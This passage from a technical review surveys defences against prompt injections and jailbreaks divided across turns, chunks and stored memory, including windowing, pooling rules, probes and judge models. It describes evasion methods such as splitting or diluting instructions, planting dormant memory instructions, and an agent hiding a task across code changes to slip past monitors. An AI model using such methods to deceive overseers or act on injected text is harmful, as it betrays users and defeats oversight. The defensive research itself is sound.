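Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* describes a variation on this design. The service flags only the most recent exchange, but some of its detectors read earlier messages as context. Lakera limits flagging this way because an old threat would otherwise trigger an alarm on every later call, when it may be too late to act on it. The application therefore has to call the service at every step, since later calls won't screen a message that was missed.

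A message that the scanner blocks can still reach the model later. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrail toolkit warns developers to add a message to the stored history only after it passes the check. If they add it before the check, the application sends the blocked message to the model on every later turn. A scanner that reads only the latest message wouldn't catch it in the history.

A second choice is to scan the last W turns together. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* includes up to 10 turns by default and scores single turns when set to 1. At turn 14 of the invoice conversation, a 10-turn window covers turns 5 to 14 and misses the email in turn 2. Harmless turns can therefore push a part out of the window, and harmless turns inside the window can dilute the score. A delay between turns can also remove a part. Cisco's *Multi-turn context* describes a buffer that holds 10 turns per session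 and by default expires after 30 minutes.

Scanning the full history covers both parts, however far apart they are. The guardian in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, works this way. It logs every message an agent produces and gives the log and each new message to a language model, which returns a suspicion score. A small classifier would have to cut a long log into token windows, which could separate the parts again. Rescanning the history also means processing more tokens with every turn. Over 20 turns of 500 tokens each, the total is 105,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 if each turn is scanned only once.

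Harmless turns can obscure an attack even when the scanner reads the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that mixing random harmless subtasks into a divided task made its goal harder to recognise. It also describes an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it. Even the full history of a conversation doesn't include parts of an attack sent elsewhere. For attacks spread over several accounts, Brown (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, proposes monitors that examine groups of users.

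The last choice is a running summary, which stays short however long the conversation becomes. Mishra and colleagues convert the user's initial aim and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure the distance between them:

drift = 1 − cos(initial aim, current summary)

This can detect a conversation that moves gradually from an innocent topic to a forbidden one. It would probably miss the invoice attack, because that conversation is about paying invoices throughout. A summary can also omit the decisive detail, and this becomes more likely as the amount of harmless material grows. A simple weighted combination of drift and two other signals reached an AUC of only about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A trained model that used the conversation's history reached 0.919 on conversations written by people.

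OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* summarises only the user's goal and checks tool calls and tool outputs against it. This suits injection better, since a money transfer stands out when the user asked about the weather. But in the invoice conversation, the user does want to pay the supplier, and only the account number is wrong.

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) compresses a conversation into a single message, such as a list with hyphens, and trains the scanner on that format. The best version caught 93.8% of multi-turn jailbreaks and reduced the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173, which would fit into one 512-token window instead of seven. Compression on that scale must remove most of the conversation, so its value against injections depends on whether it keeps the tool outputs.

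### A test of different window sizes

Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested how much history helps a jailbreak detector called GradSafe. A gradient describes how a model's internal parameters would have to change to make a particular output more likely. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a compliant reply beginning "Sure" and computes the gradient for that reply. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the score is the similarity to a stored average:

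score(x) = cos(gradient for x, average unsafe gradient)

The researchers expected that scoring only the latest turn would discard the context that a multi-turn attack builds up, and that scoring the whole history would mix the attack with every harmless turn around it. They therefore scored a window that ends at each user turn and includes up to W − 1 earlier user turns. With W = 3, the window at turn 5 contains the user's messages from turns 3, 4 and 5. The conversation's score is the highest window score. With W = 1, this is the same as scanning each user message as it arrives.

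They compared 537 human-written jailbreak conversations with 2,000 harmless conversations of similar length from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. They also tested 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method that starts with an innocent question and narrows it step by step. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement.

| User turns scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
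|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, adding history made the detector worse at recognising human attacks. At a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 50.8% of them with single turns and 32.0% with the full history. Short windows also did better on conversations of seven or more user turns, with an AUC of 0.862 for single turns and 0.741 for the full history. Sheta and Masoudi attribute this to dilution, because each harmless turn pulls the gradient away from the unsafe direction. When they tried to subtract the effect of the surrounding context, the three-turn AUC fell further, to 0.717 at best.

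Scoring single turns also failed against Crescendo, a gradual attack, where it did no better than chance. Longer windows gave successful attacks lower scores than ordinary conversations. Crescendo's messages are neutral and formal, and the harmful content usually appears in the model's reply, which this detector doesn't scan.

Dilution can't explain the results on Qwen, where the full history did slightly better than any window, though all the scores were close to chance. The best window therefore depends on the detector and the model behind it. Full-history scanning can also work well with a different detector. Mishra and colleagues report an AUC of 0.997 for the safety classifier Qwen3Guard, but their conversations had only three user turns, so little dilution was possible.

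The choice of harmless test conversations affected the results more than the window size did. Against polished harmless conversations written by a language model, the three-turn detector had an AUC of 0.984. However, a threshold that flagged 8.7% of those conversations flagged 90.9% of real harmless conversations. OpenAI also tested its jailbreak detector on synthetic harmless conversations, so the AUC of 0.999 with GPT-4.1 may overstate how well it works on real traffic. Even on that test, the detector's default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

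### Agents that use tools

Dividing a harmful task over several turns also makes agents more likely to carry it out. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the MT-AgentRisk benchmark from 365 harmful single-turn tasks involving files, databases, web browsers and other tools. A language model rewrote each task as 2 to 7 turns, averaging 3.19.

The attack success rate rose 16 percentage points on average across six models released in 2025. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate went from 44.7% to about 72%. GPT-5.2's rate rose 14.2 points to 51%, the lowest multi-turn rate the researchers highlight.

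Only 30.4% of the sequences divide the task into subtasks. The other 69.6% keep it whole but hide it behind an extra step, for instance by giving a destructive command a harmless name and later asking the agent to run it by that name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 69.4% of the divided tasks and 73.2% of the hidden ones. The benchmark therefore shows that several turns are riskier than one, but not that splitting the task is the most effective way to use them.

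In a test of 70 tasks, Li and colleagues also inserted unrelated tasks between the original turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied more often as the number of turns grew, so harmless turns can weaken an agent's resistance as well as lower a scanner's score.

LlamaFirewall, the Meta framework that includes Prompt Guard 2, reduced the attack success rate by only 3% in a test of 100 tasks. This is unsurprising, since a user who asks an agent to delete files isn't trying to override earlier instructions. The paper's own defence has the agent try each new tool in a sandbox and write safety lessons, which it then receives in its context. On the same tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 88% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 81% to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate test, Claude refused none of 170 harmless tasks with these lessons in place.

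### What carries over to injected content

These two studies give only indirect evidence about injection. GradSafe scored only user messages, so in the invoice example it would have processed neither the email nor the file. Also, a user attacking a model can read each reply and adjust the next message, but someone who plants an email usually can't.

The proportion of attack text also differs. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) treats every turn of an MT-AgentRisk attack as part of the attack, but in the invoice conversation only two of fourteen turns contain the attacker's text, and the honest user supplies the filler. Dilution could therefore be a greater problem for injection scanners, especially since Biswas found that ordinary prose lowers their scores even within a single document.

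More turns don't help every attack. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, compared single-turn and multi-turn attempts at three of its levels. Prompt injection caused one unauthorised transfer in 1,358 single-turn attempts and one in 1,341 multi-turn attempts. Forged receipts caused one in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. An average over all attack types would not show that almost the whole increase came from forged receipts.

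### Instructions stored in memory

Many assistants save information about the user for later conversations, so an instruction can outlast the session it arrived in. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested this on a simulated email assistant. A single malicious email caused the assistant to store an instruction, which stayed inactive until the user discussed a sensitive subject such as health or tax. The assistant then emailed the user's message to the attacker.

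After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still worked 80% to 100% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on how the assistant stored its history. On GPT-5 mini, the range was 15% to 85%. The instruction and the private information it targets can therefore be months apart, so a scan limited to one session can't cover both.

The stored instruction is usually in one piece, so a scanner has a fair chance of catching it when the email first arrives. If the scanner misses it, the instruction returns in later sessions as part of the system prompt, which F5's scanner skips by default and Lakera doesn't screen at all. Developers who store text from outside sources should scan memory entries separately, when the assistant saves them and again when it retrieves them.

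Das and colleagues also tried limiting each memory entry to 80 characters, partly to break up the attacker's instruction. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reduced the attack success rate from 85% to 30% when the assistant retrieved chunks of past conversations. The rate stayed at 85% when the assistant kept an explicit list of facts. The researchers note that a compact instruction can fit within the limit. The list design also gives the model every entry in every session, so an attacker might be able to split an instruction across several short entries that the model receives together.

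## Can weak signals from several chunks be combined?

Adding up weak scores from several chunks can catch a divided instruction that max pooling misses, but only if the instruction's parts score higher than harmless text. Only one published example supports this approach. If the parts score no higher, the application has to combine the chunks' text, or a model's internal representation of it, before scoring.

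### Four ways to pool the same scores

Suppose a scanner scores three texts of five chunks each. The first has a whole instruction in one chunk, which scores 0.90. The second has an instruction that an attacker has spread over three chunks, which score 0.30, 0.32 and 0.28. The third is harmless. All the other chunks score 0.02. The table shows the result of each pooling rule on these invented scores, before and after 45 more harmless chunks are added to each text.

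| Rule | One strong chunk | Three weak chunks | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90, then 0.90 | 0.32, then 0.32 | 0.02, then 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.20, then 0.04 | 0.19, then 0.04 | 0.02, then 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.98, then 1.88 | 0.94, then 1.84 | 0.10, then 1.00 |
| Number of chunks above 0.1 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 | 0, then 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum catches the strong chunk at both lengths but misses the weak ones. The mean misses both attacks even in the short texts. The sum catches both, but it also flags any harmless text of 25 chunks or more.

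A rule that flags a text when two or more chunks score above 0.1 catches the weak chunks but misses the strong one. It avoids false positives here only because every harmless chunk scores 0.02. If one harmless chunk in a hundred scored above 0.1, independently of the others, the rule would flag about 9% of harmless 50-chunk texts.

The mean of the chunk scores can't exceed the maximum, so at the same threshold, averaging can't catch anything that max pooling misses. Corll shows that this holds for weighted averages too. In five of nine handwritten test conversations, every user message matched a suspicious pattern, but the weighted average stayed between 0.3 and 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7.

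Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds a bonus for persistence:

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns that match a pattern + other bonuses

The other bonuses are for signs such as several kinds of suspicious pattern or steadily rising scores. Under the formula, four turns that each score 0.5 total 0.95, whereas their average is 0.5. On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations. The test favoured the formula, because Corll composed nearly all the attacks from sentences in the same categories the patterns cover. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other datasets, where the attacks used innocuous language.

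Harmless text also lowers the persistence bonus. If every chunk of a text matches and the highest score is 0.3, the total is 0.75 and the application blocks the text. If the highest score is the same but only three chunks in 50 match, the total is 0.33. Of the 54 attacks that Corll's formula missed, 15 began with harmless turns that lowered the share of matches.

### Summing only the excess

Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that ignores ordinary windows instead of averaging them in. It has four steps:

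1. Measure the background. They scored 2,000 harmless long inputs, built like their attacks but without the malicious tokens, and took the 99th percentile, 0.1093.
2. Subtract 0.1093 from each window's score and replace any negative result with zero. The remainder is the window's excess.
3. Keep only runs of at least two adjacent windows that score above the background.
4. Add up the excess within each run, and flag the text if the highest total is at least 0.5.

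Their example is a prompt asking for an impassioned proposal of something resembling illegal hacking. When they spread it through filler, three adjacent windows scored 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157 on the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. Max pooling gave the text 0.3218 and passed it. The new rule gives:

(0.3184 − 0.1093) + (0.3218 − 0.1093) + (0.3157 − 0.1093) = 0.628

This is above 0.5, so the rule flags the text. Flagging takes three adjacent windows if each scores 0.3, six at 0.2 and 47 at 0.12. Windows that score at or below the background add nothing, so ordinary text doesn't raise the total as it would with a plain sum.

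The rule can't replace max pooling, because its total is zero unless two adjacent windows exceed the background. An undivided injection that scores 0.99 in a single window would therefore pass. A developer would have to use both rules and block the text if either score reached its threshold.

Zhou and colleagues require a run of high-scoring windows because high scores in harmless text tended to be isolated, as in their example of the detective-story request. Max pooling would still flag that request, so flagging text when either rule fires keeps all of max pooling's false alarms. Whether the request was a false alarm is also debatable, because it told the model to treat it as a system reset and forget its previous rules.

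Overlapping windows undermine the run requirement. The windows in the published example lay end to end, but with a half-window overlap, almost every short phrase falls in two neighbouring windows, so one suspicious phrase in a harmless text could form a run by itself. A developer who overlaps windows would probably need to require a run of at least three windows and measure the background again.

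*SafeDream* (2026), a jailbreak detector for conversations, uses a related rule that doesn't need an unbroken run. It converts each turn's score p to log-odds, which is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and keeps a running total:

total = max(0, previous total + log-odds of this turn − average log-odds in harmless conversations)

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level. Turns that look more harmless than average lower the total, but they don't necessarily erase the evidence from earlier turns. Because the detector subtracts only the average, it leaves no margin for random variation, and the total could drift upwards in a very long harmless text.

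### How far the published example goes

The example shows that the excess-sum rule can recover an attack, but not how often it does. Zhou and colleagues call the validation preliminary and leave open how well the rule would work against an attacker who adapts to it. They say the background level performed well on 1,000 held-out inputs, but give no detection or false-positive rate for the full rule.

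The example also comes from the grouped layout, where max pooling already catches many prompts. A better pooling rule would be most useful in the dispersed layout, where max pooling catches almost none.

Other scores in the same paper suggest that the rule would often fail. An order to ignore the directions and write a secret in hexadecimal passed the larger Prompt Guard 2 model with a score of 0.0153. No window scored above the background, so the excess sum would be zero. Most of the other listed prompts that passed this scanner also scored below 0.1093. Even signals above the background wouldn't count if ordinary windows separated them, because they wouldn't form a run.

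### When every chunk scores like harmless text

A pooling rule receives only the chunk scores, so if a harmless page and an attacked page produce the same list of scores, the rule must flag both or neither. More generally, if attacked and harmless pages have the same distribution of score lists, the rule's true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate, whatever its formula or threshold.

A small difference in scores can help, but only if it recurs in many chunks. Suppose chunk scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, and every chunk of an attacked text scores 0.01 higher on average. To catch 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, a sum would need this many chunks:

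n = ((2.33 + 1.28) × 0.05 / 0.01)² ≈ 326

An instruction split into two parts may affect only two chunks. Lee and colleagues also designed their attack to weaken the signal in each part, by telling the model that generated the parts to make each one look benign or incomplete on its own. The two office notes about Thai food are an even clearer example of weak signals, since a scanner should give each note a low score.

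### Joining pieces and scanning them again

The text of the chunks may still contain information that their scores leave out. Zhou and colleagues suggest a two-stage scanner that picks out high-risk fragments, joins them and scans the combined text, but they didn't test it.

The joined text can reveal the instruction only if the first stage selects all the essential parts. Selection by score fails when those parts score like harmless text. The selected passages also have to be short. Ten passages of 50 tokens fit in one 512-token window, but ten full windows add up to 5,120 tokens, which the scanner would have to split again. Joining unrelated passages could also create odd text that the scanner wrongly flags.

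*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of joining segments that doesn't depend on their separate scores. The method locates injected text in data already known to contain some. It finds the shortest opening stretch that a detector flags, removes the last segment, and repeats until the detector no longer flags what remains. The earlier segments give the detector context for a fragment that may look harmless alone.

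The detector is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model. Its prompt tells it to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If it doesn't repeat the key, the text probably contains a competing instruction.

Jia and colleagues tested this on reviews of 30 products. For each product, they split one injected prompt across three consecutive reviews and added seven harmless ones. They used a handwritten attack and an optimised one, and the table lists the results in that order.

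| Method | Malicious reviews missed | Harmless reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard detector, each review alone | 69%, 82% | 60%, 19% |
| Detector trained on segments, each review alone | 32%, 64% | 44%, 68% |
| Detector trained on segments, full method with joining | 2%, 4% | 1%, 0% |

Joining accounts for only part of the improvement, because the full method also looks for passages that don't fit the surrounding text. In another test, Jia and colleagues kept that step and changed only whether the detector scored segments alone or joined. They measured how closely the located text matched the true injection, on a scale from 0 to 1. Joining raised the result from 0.55 to 0.92 with the standard detector, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 with the one trained on segments. With a weaker detector, the result fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Joining seems to help most when a detector judges whole texts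 well but fragments poorly.

This method would not work with a 512-token scanner on the 10,000-token page, because the joined stretch could be almost as long as the page. Even with a larger model, the method is less effective on long text. In Liu and colleagues' tests on academic papers, the attack success rate against PromptLocate was 13% when the input contained only a paper's abstract and 45% when it contained the full paper.

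### Selecting passages by their influence

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) selects passages by their influence on the agent rather than by how suspicious they look. When the agent proposes an action, a language model processes the task, the context and the action together. The system uses this model's attention weights to estimate which parts of the context influenced the action most. By default, it joins three passages of 210 tokens each. A 4-billion-parameter model then judges the joined text, using the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as injection.

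On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. The check took 8.2 seconds on average. It runs after the protected model has read the text, so it can only stop the model from acting on it.

Measuring which passages influence an agent's action might identify parts of a divided instruction that a chunk scanner would pass. If an agent orders Thai food because of a wiki page and a calendar entry, both should influence the order. But Wang and colleagues report no test with deliberately divided instructions, and three passages may not be enough for an instruction scattered over ten places. Even given both the wiki page and the calendar entry, the judging model might approve the order, because its rules allow harmless instructions that are necessary for the user's task.

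The selection step also added little in some tests. Attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded at most 1% of the time when the judging model received the whole context. Selection helped more on a code-completion dataset, where it reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 10% to 3%. Much of the system's strength therefore seems to come from the judging model and its rules.

### Combining representations instead of scores

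A scanner computes hundreds of numbers to represent a chunk before reducing them to one score. A learned aggregator combines the representations of several chunks before scoring them together. Two chunks that both score 0.02 can have very different representations, so the limit on score-only rules doesn't apply to the aggregator. It still has to learn from examples which combinations are malicious.

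Combining representations isn't always much better than combining scores. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares several designs for detecting false statements in long model responses. The best design keeps the highest value of each feature across all tokens, so different parts of a response can contribute different features. On responses of up to 1,024 tokens from the largest model tested, it had an AUC of 0.788, compared with 0.783 and 0.784 for two methods that pool separate token scores.

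*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned aggregator for conversations. One model processes each turn separately and produces a summary representation. A smaller model then compares the summaries and can also use the representations of individual tokens for more detail.

On 14,038 conversations, the system caught 92.1% of jailbreaks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. Detection became significantly worse when a simple average replaced the comparison between turns. This suggests the relations between turns contain useful evidence, though the test didn't include injections in documents.

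The design also limits input length, keeping 256 tokens of each turn and only the latest 24 turns. If a 10,000-token tool output counted as one turn, the system would discard more than 97% of it. If a developer treated each 256-token chunk as a turn, the system would cover 6,144 tokens, or about 61% of the output.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use representations from the protected model itself. Their probes are small classifiers that take the model's internal state at each token as input. The researchers found that averaging can dilute a short harmful passage in a long prompt. One of their designs, MultiMax, instead trains several scoring functions, called heads, and adds up the highest value that each produces anywhere in the text:

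score = max(head 1) + max(head 2) + … + max(head H)

One head can respond to a token near the beginning and another to a token near the end, so the score can combine evidence from distant parts of the text without adding up thousands of harmless values. Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the tests covered requests for help with cyberattacks, not injected instructions. The techniques also did not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapted to the probes.

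## Does scanning the whole context at once solve the problem?

A scanner that reads the whole context at once receives every part of a divided instruction, but it can still miss them. *LongGuard* reports that safety classifiers missed most harmful passages in very long texts, even when each passage was in one piece. Some newer designs handle long text much better, but no published test seems to have measured whether a whole-context scanner catches an injection scattered through a long text.

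### What a single pass adds

In the office-lunch example, the colleague's choice of restaurant depends on a wiki note and a calendar note together. If f is the scanner's scoring function, the two kinds of scanner compute different scores:

chunk scanner: max(f(wiki note), f(calendar note))

whole-context scanner: f(wiki note + calendar note + user's request)

Each note is harmless on its own, so the chunk scanner's score should be low. The whole-context score can be high, because a model that processes both notes together can relate them to each other and to the user's request.

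Scanning the whole context at once solves the problem only if the text fits in the scanner's window and the scanner can pick out the relevant parts and work out what they mean together. Fitting the text in is now often easy. For example, Google Cloud's Model Armor accepts 65,536 tokens, more than six times the length of the 10,000-token page. But the amount of text a scanner accepts is a poor guide to how well it detects something inside that text.

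### Harmful passages in long text

*LongGuard* covers 13 models that detect harmful content. Two of them have both a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 classifiers in the results. The researchers took short harmful and harmless examples from 17 existing benchmarks and placed each one at one of five positions in neutral Wikipedia text. The finished inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. (All lengths in the paper are in words, including those in the tests with conversation and code as filler, so the longest inputs are over 40,000 tokens.)

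The detection rate for harmful examples fell by 50 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest inputs. At 32,768 words, the classifiers caught about 23% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flagged or failed to give a readable answer for about 12% of the harmless ones.

The classifiers differed widely. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. At the longest length, WildGuard's output was also unreadable for 39.7% of inputs. An application needs a rule for handling unreadable output, as it does for skipped scans.

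On prompts, the classifiers also did better when the harmful passage was at the very beginning or end than when it was further in. This gap grew from 6.7 percentage points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, position made little difference to whether a model combined the parts of a divided request. Placing an attack in the middle of a long text might therefore make it harder to detect without weakening it, although the two experiments tested different models.

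### Why detection falls

The longer inputs contained more harmless text, so either the length or the harmless text could have caused the decline. To separate the two, the researchers also filled long inputs with only copies of the harmful passage.

| Rest of the input | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% |

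Detection fell by 51 points with added harmless text and by 18 points with added copies of the harmful passage, so most of the loss came from dilution. The comparison doesn't isolate dilution exactly, because repeating a passage also gives a classifier more chances to flag it. Detection was also higher when harmful text made up more of the prompt. The classifiers caught 73.7% of prompts in which the harmful passage made up at least half of the text, and 31.7% of those in which it made up less than 0.5%. The 40-token instruction in the running example makes up 0.4% of its page.

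*LongGuard* traces the dilution to attention. When one of these classifiers produces its verdict, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose each of the k tokens in a harmful passage attracts r times as much weight as an ordinary token, in a text of n tokens. Then:

share of attention on the passage = k × r / (k × r + n − k)

With k = 40 and r = 20, the passage gets 63% of the attention in a 512-token window but only 7% on the 10,000-token page. These values of k and r are invented, and the measured decline was smaller. In six classifiers, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew 128-fold. Hiding the filler from these classifiers raised detection in long inputs from 47.8% to 70.2%, which supports the explanation.

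### Two remedies that need no retraining

The first remedy in *LongGuard* is chunking, with pieces of 64 to 512 words.

The other remedy, attention-head sharpening, still scans the whole text in a single pass. Attention heads compute the weights, and a small share of them respond much more strongly to harmful passages than to filler. Sharpening divides the raw scores of those heads by a number below 1 before turning them into weights, which exaggerates the differences between tokens. Dividing by 0.5 squares the ratio r, so 20 becomes 400. On the 10,000-token page, this would raise the passage's share of attention from 7% to 62% in the sharpened heads. The method requires access to the classifier's internals, so it doesn't work with a closed scanning service.

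The researchers chose each remedy's settings according to the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a classifier catches most harmful inputs and most of what it flags is harmful. Averaged over six classifiers, F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0 with chunking and to 76.4 with sharpening. The false-positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking and to 21.9% with sharpening. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which already handled long text fairly well, gained little from either method.

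Chunking therefore made up for the weakness of a single pass better than sharpening did. It works when the harmful passage is in one piece, but an attacker can again avoid detection by dividing an instruction between chunks. Sharpening keeps all the parts in the same pass, but it only amplifies existing differences in attention. If the parts of a divided instruction attract no more attention than ordinary words, r is 1, and squaring it still gives 1.

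### Reducing a long text to one vector

Some scanners convert a whole text into a single vector (a list of numbers) before scoring it. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested one such scanner, kNNGuard. It compares each new prompt with 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples and scores it by the labels of the 13 most similar. It makes this comparison in two ways, one using a language model's internal state after the prompt's last token and the other using a vector from a small embedding model that truncates its input at 256 tokens.

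Ronchetti used two tasks, detecting harmful content and checking whether an answer agreed with a preceding passage. On inputs of up to 256 tokens, the internal-state method had an AUC of 0.742 for detecting harmful content and 0.994 for checking answers. The table gives its AUC on inputs over 1,000 tokens, averaged over two language models with about 4 billion parameters each.

| Method on long inputs | Harmful content | Answer checked against a passage |
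|---|---|---|
| Compare with short examples | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Compare with long examples | 0.722 | 0.607 |
| Compare with long examples, at every 256th token | 0.828 | 0.562 |

Much of the original failure came from comparing long prompts with short examples, because a model's internal state changes with text length. Reading the state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores further improved the detection of harmful content. The readings all came from one pass over the text, so each could reflect all the text before it.

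The embedding method used windows of about 256 tokens with a 64-token overlap, which raised its AUC for harmful content only slightly, from 0.847 to 0.853. The original embedding model had scored 0.894 on only the first 256 tokens, better than the model that took in the whole prompt. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the embedding models were different.

Truncation did little damage here because the harmful content ran through the whole prompt. Windows from the beginning, middle and end each had an AUC above 0.80. The audit therefore shows that several readings can beat a single final one, but it is weak evidence that scanning in windows detects a short harmful passage hidden in harmless text. The chunking results in *LongGuard* are better evidence for that.

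Checking an answer against a passage is closer to detecting a divided instruction, since the scanner must compare two distant pieces of text. The embedding method did no better than chance, and on long inputs its 256-token limit always cut off the answer. With the internal-state method, the extra readings lowered the AUC from 0.607 to 0.562, because every reading before the end came too early to include the whole answer. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so the drop may be partly due to chance. Even 0.607 is well below the 0.853 that the method reached on inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens. Comparing distant parts may therefore become much harder as the text grows, but the short and long inputs probably came from different source datasets, which could also explain some of the decline.

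### Probes on the protected model

A probe takes the protected model's internal states as input, so it has no separate context window and can cover anything the model has processed. Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes for Gemini transfer from short training texts to very long ones. They inserted harmful requests about cyberattacks into prompts full of code. The harmless prompts in the same test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares several probes with Gemini models used as judges, which were given the prompt and instructed to classify it.

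| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens, trained on short text | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on short text | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long text | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest rolling average, trained on short text | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 13.4% | 0.2% |
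| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Probes that averaged over the whole prompt failed almost completely when their training texts were short. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much, partly because the internal states for that much text don't fit in the training hardware's memory.

Changing how the probe combines tokens worked nearly as well. The rolling-average probe gives each token a score v and a weight α, computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and keeps the highest:

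score = highest value of (sum of α × v) / (sum of α) over any ten adjacent tokens

Adding harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower this score, but it gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Some related designs raised many. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads, for example, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts.

The rolling average resembles max pooling over very short chunks, but a chunk scanner processes each chunk in isolation, while the protected model's internal state at any token can depend on all the text before it. If the model connects two distant parts of an instruction while reading, a probe might detect the connection at a single token. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this, because each of their long attacks contained a complete request.

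### Probes for injections

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) says that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Kale and Vishwanath tested such probes on six open models running AgentDojo tasks. Each probe used the model's state just before the agent's next reply, when the model had processed the whole conversation.

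They found that a probe can do well in the usual test without detecting injections. In that test, the harmless examples come from other points in the attacked conversations, where the text tends to be shorter. A simple classifier given only seven numbers, describing text lengths and position in the conversation, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. Training on examples of both kinds and using a different type of classifier reduced these rates to 17% and 11%.

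With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the improved probe also caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 79% for the standard probe. Most of that gain came from the new classifier rather than the new data. In applications not used in training, the improved probe caught 82%, about the same as the standard probe's 80%.

These were complete injections in conversations much shorter than the Gemini prompts. Liu and colleagues tested PIShield, another detector that uses a model's internal states, on their long documents. It flagged none of the harmless ones, but the share of injections it missed ranged from 13% in code changes to 85% in emails. So the Gemini probes' success on long text doesn't seem to extend to every detector that uses internal states.

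### AgentWatcher on long documents

AgentWatcher reads the whole context but sends only three influential passages to a judge. To choose them, it slides a 10-token window over the context, finds the three places with the highest average attention, and keeps 150 tokens before each one and 50 after. Wang and colleagues chose a sliding window because attribution methods that cut the text into fixed segments can split an injected instruction at a boundary.

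They tested it on six datasets of long documents, using plain injected instructions and stronger ones that combined several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The table gives the average attack success rate across the datasets.

| Defence | Plain instruction | Combined tricks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 57.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 34.5% | 44.5% |
| PIGuard | 30.7% | 38.8% |
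| Judge with the three passages (AgentWatcher) | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Judge with fixed segments chosen by attention | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Judge with the whole context | 5.8% | 0.3% |

The judge did almost as well with the whole context as with AgentWatcher's three passages, and it did worse with fixed segments than with either. Narrowing the text helps only if the selection keeps the instruction intact. The judge may have beaten Prompt Guard and PIGuard partly because it had the user's task, the proposed action and the rules, none of which they received.

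Scanning the whole context may be safer for a divided instruction, because a part that the selection step leaves out never reaches the judge. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the selection to the most recent texts when an agent's task becomes very long. This could exclude an early part of a divided instruction, such as the email in the invoice conversation.

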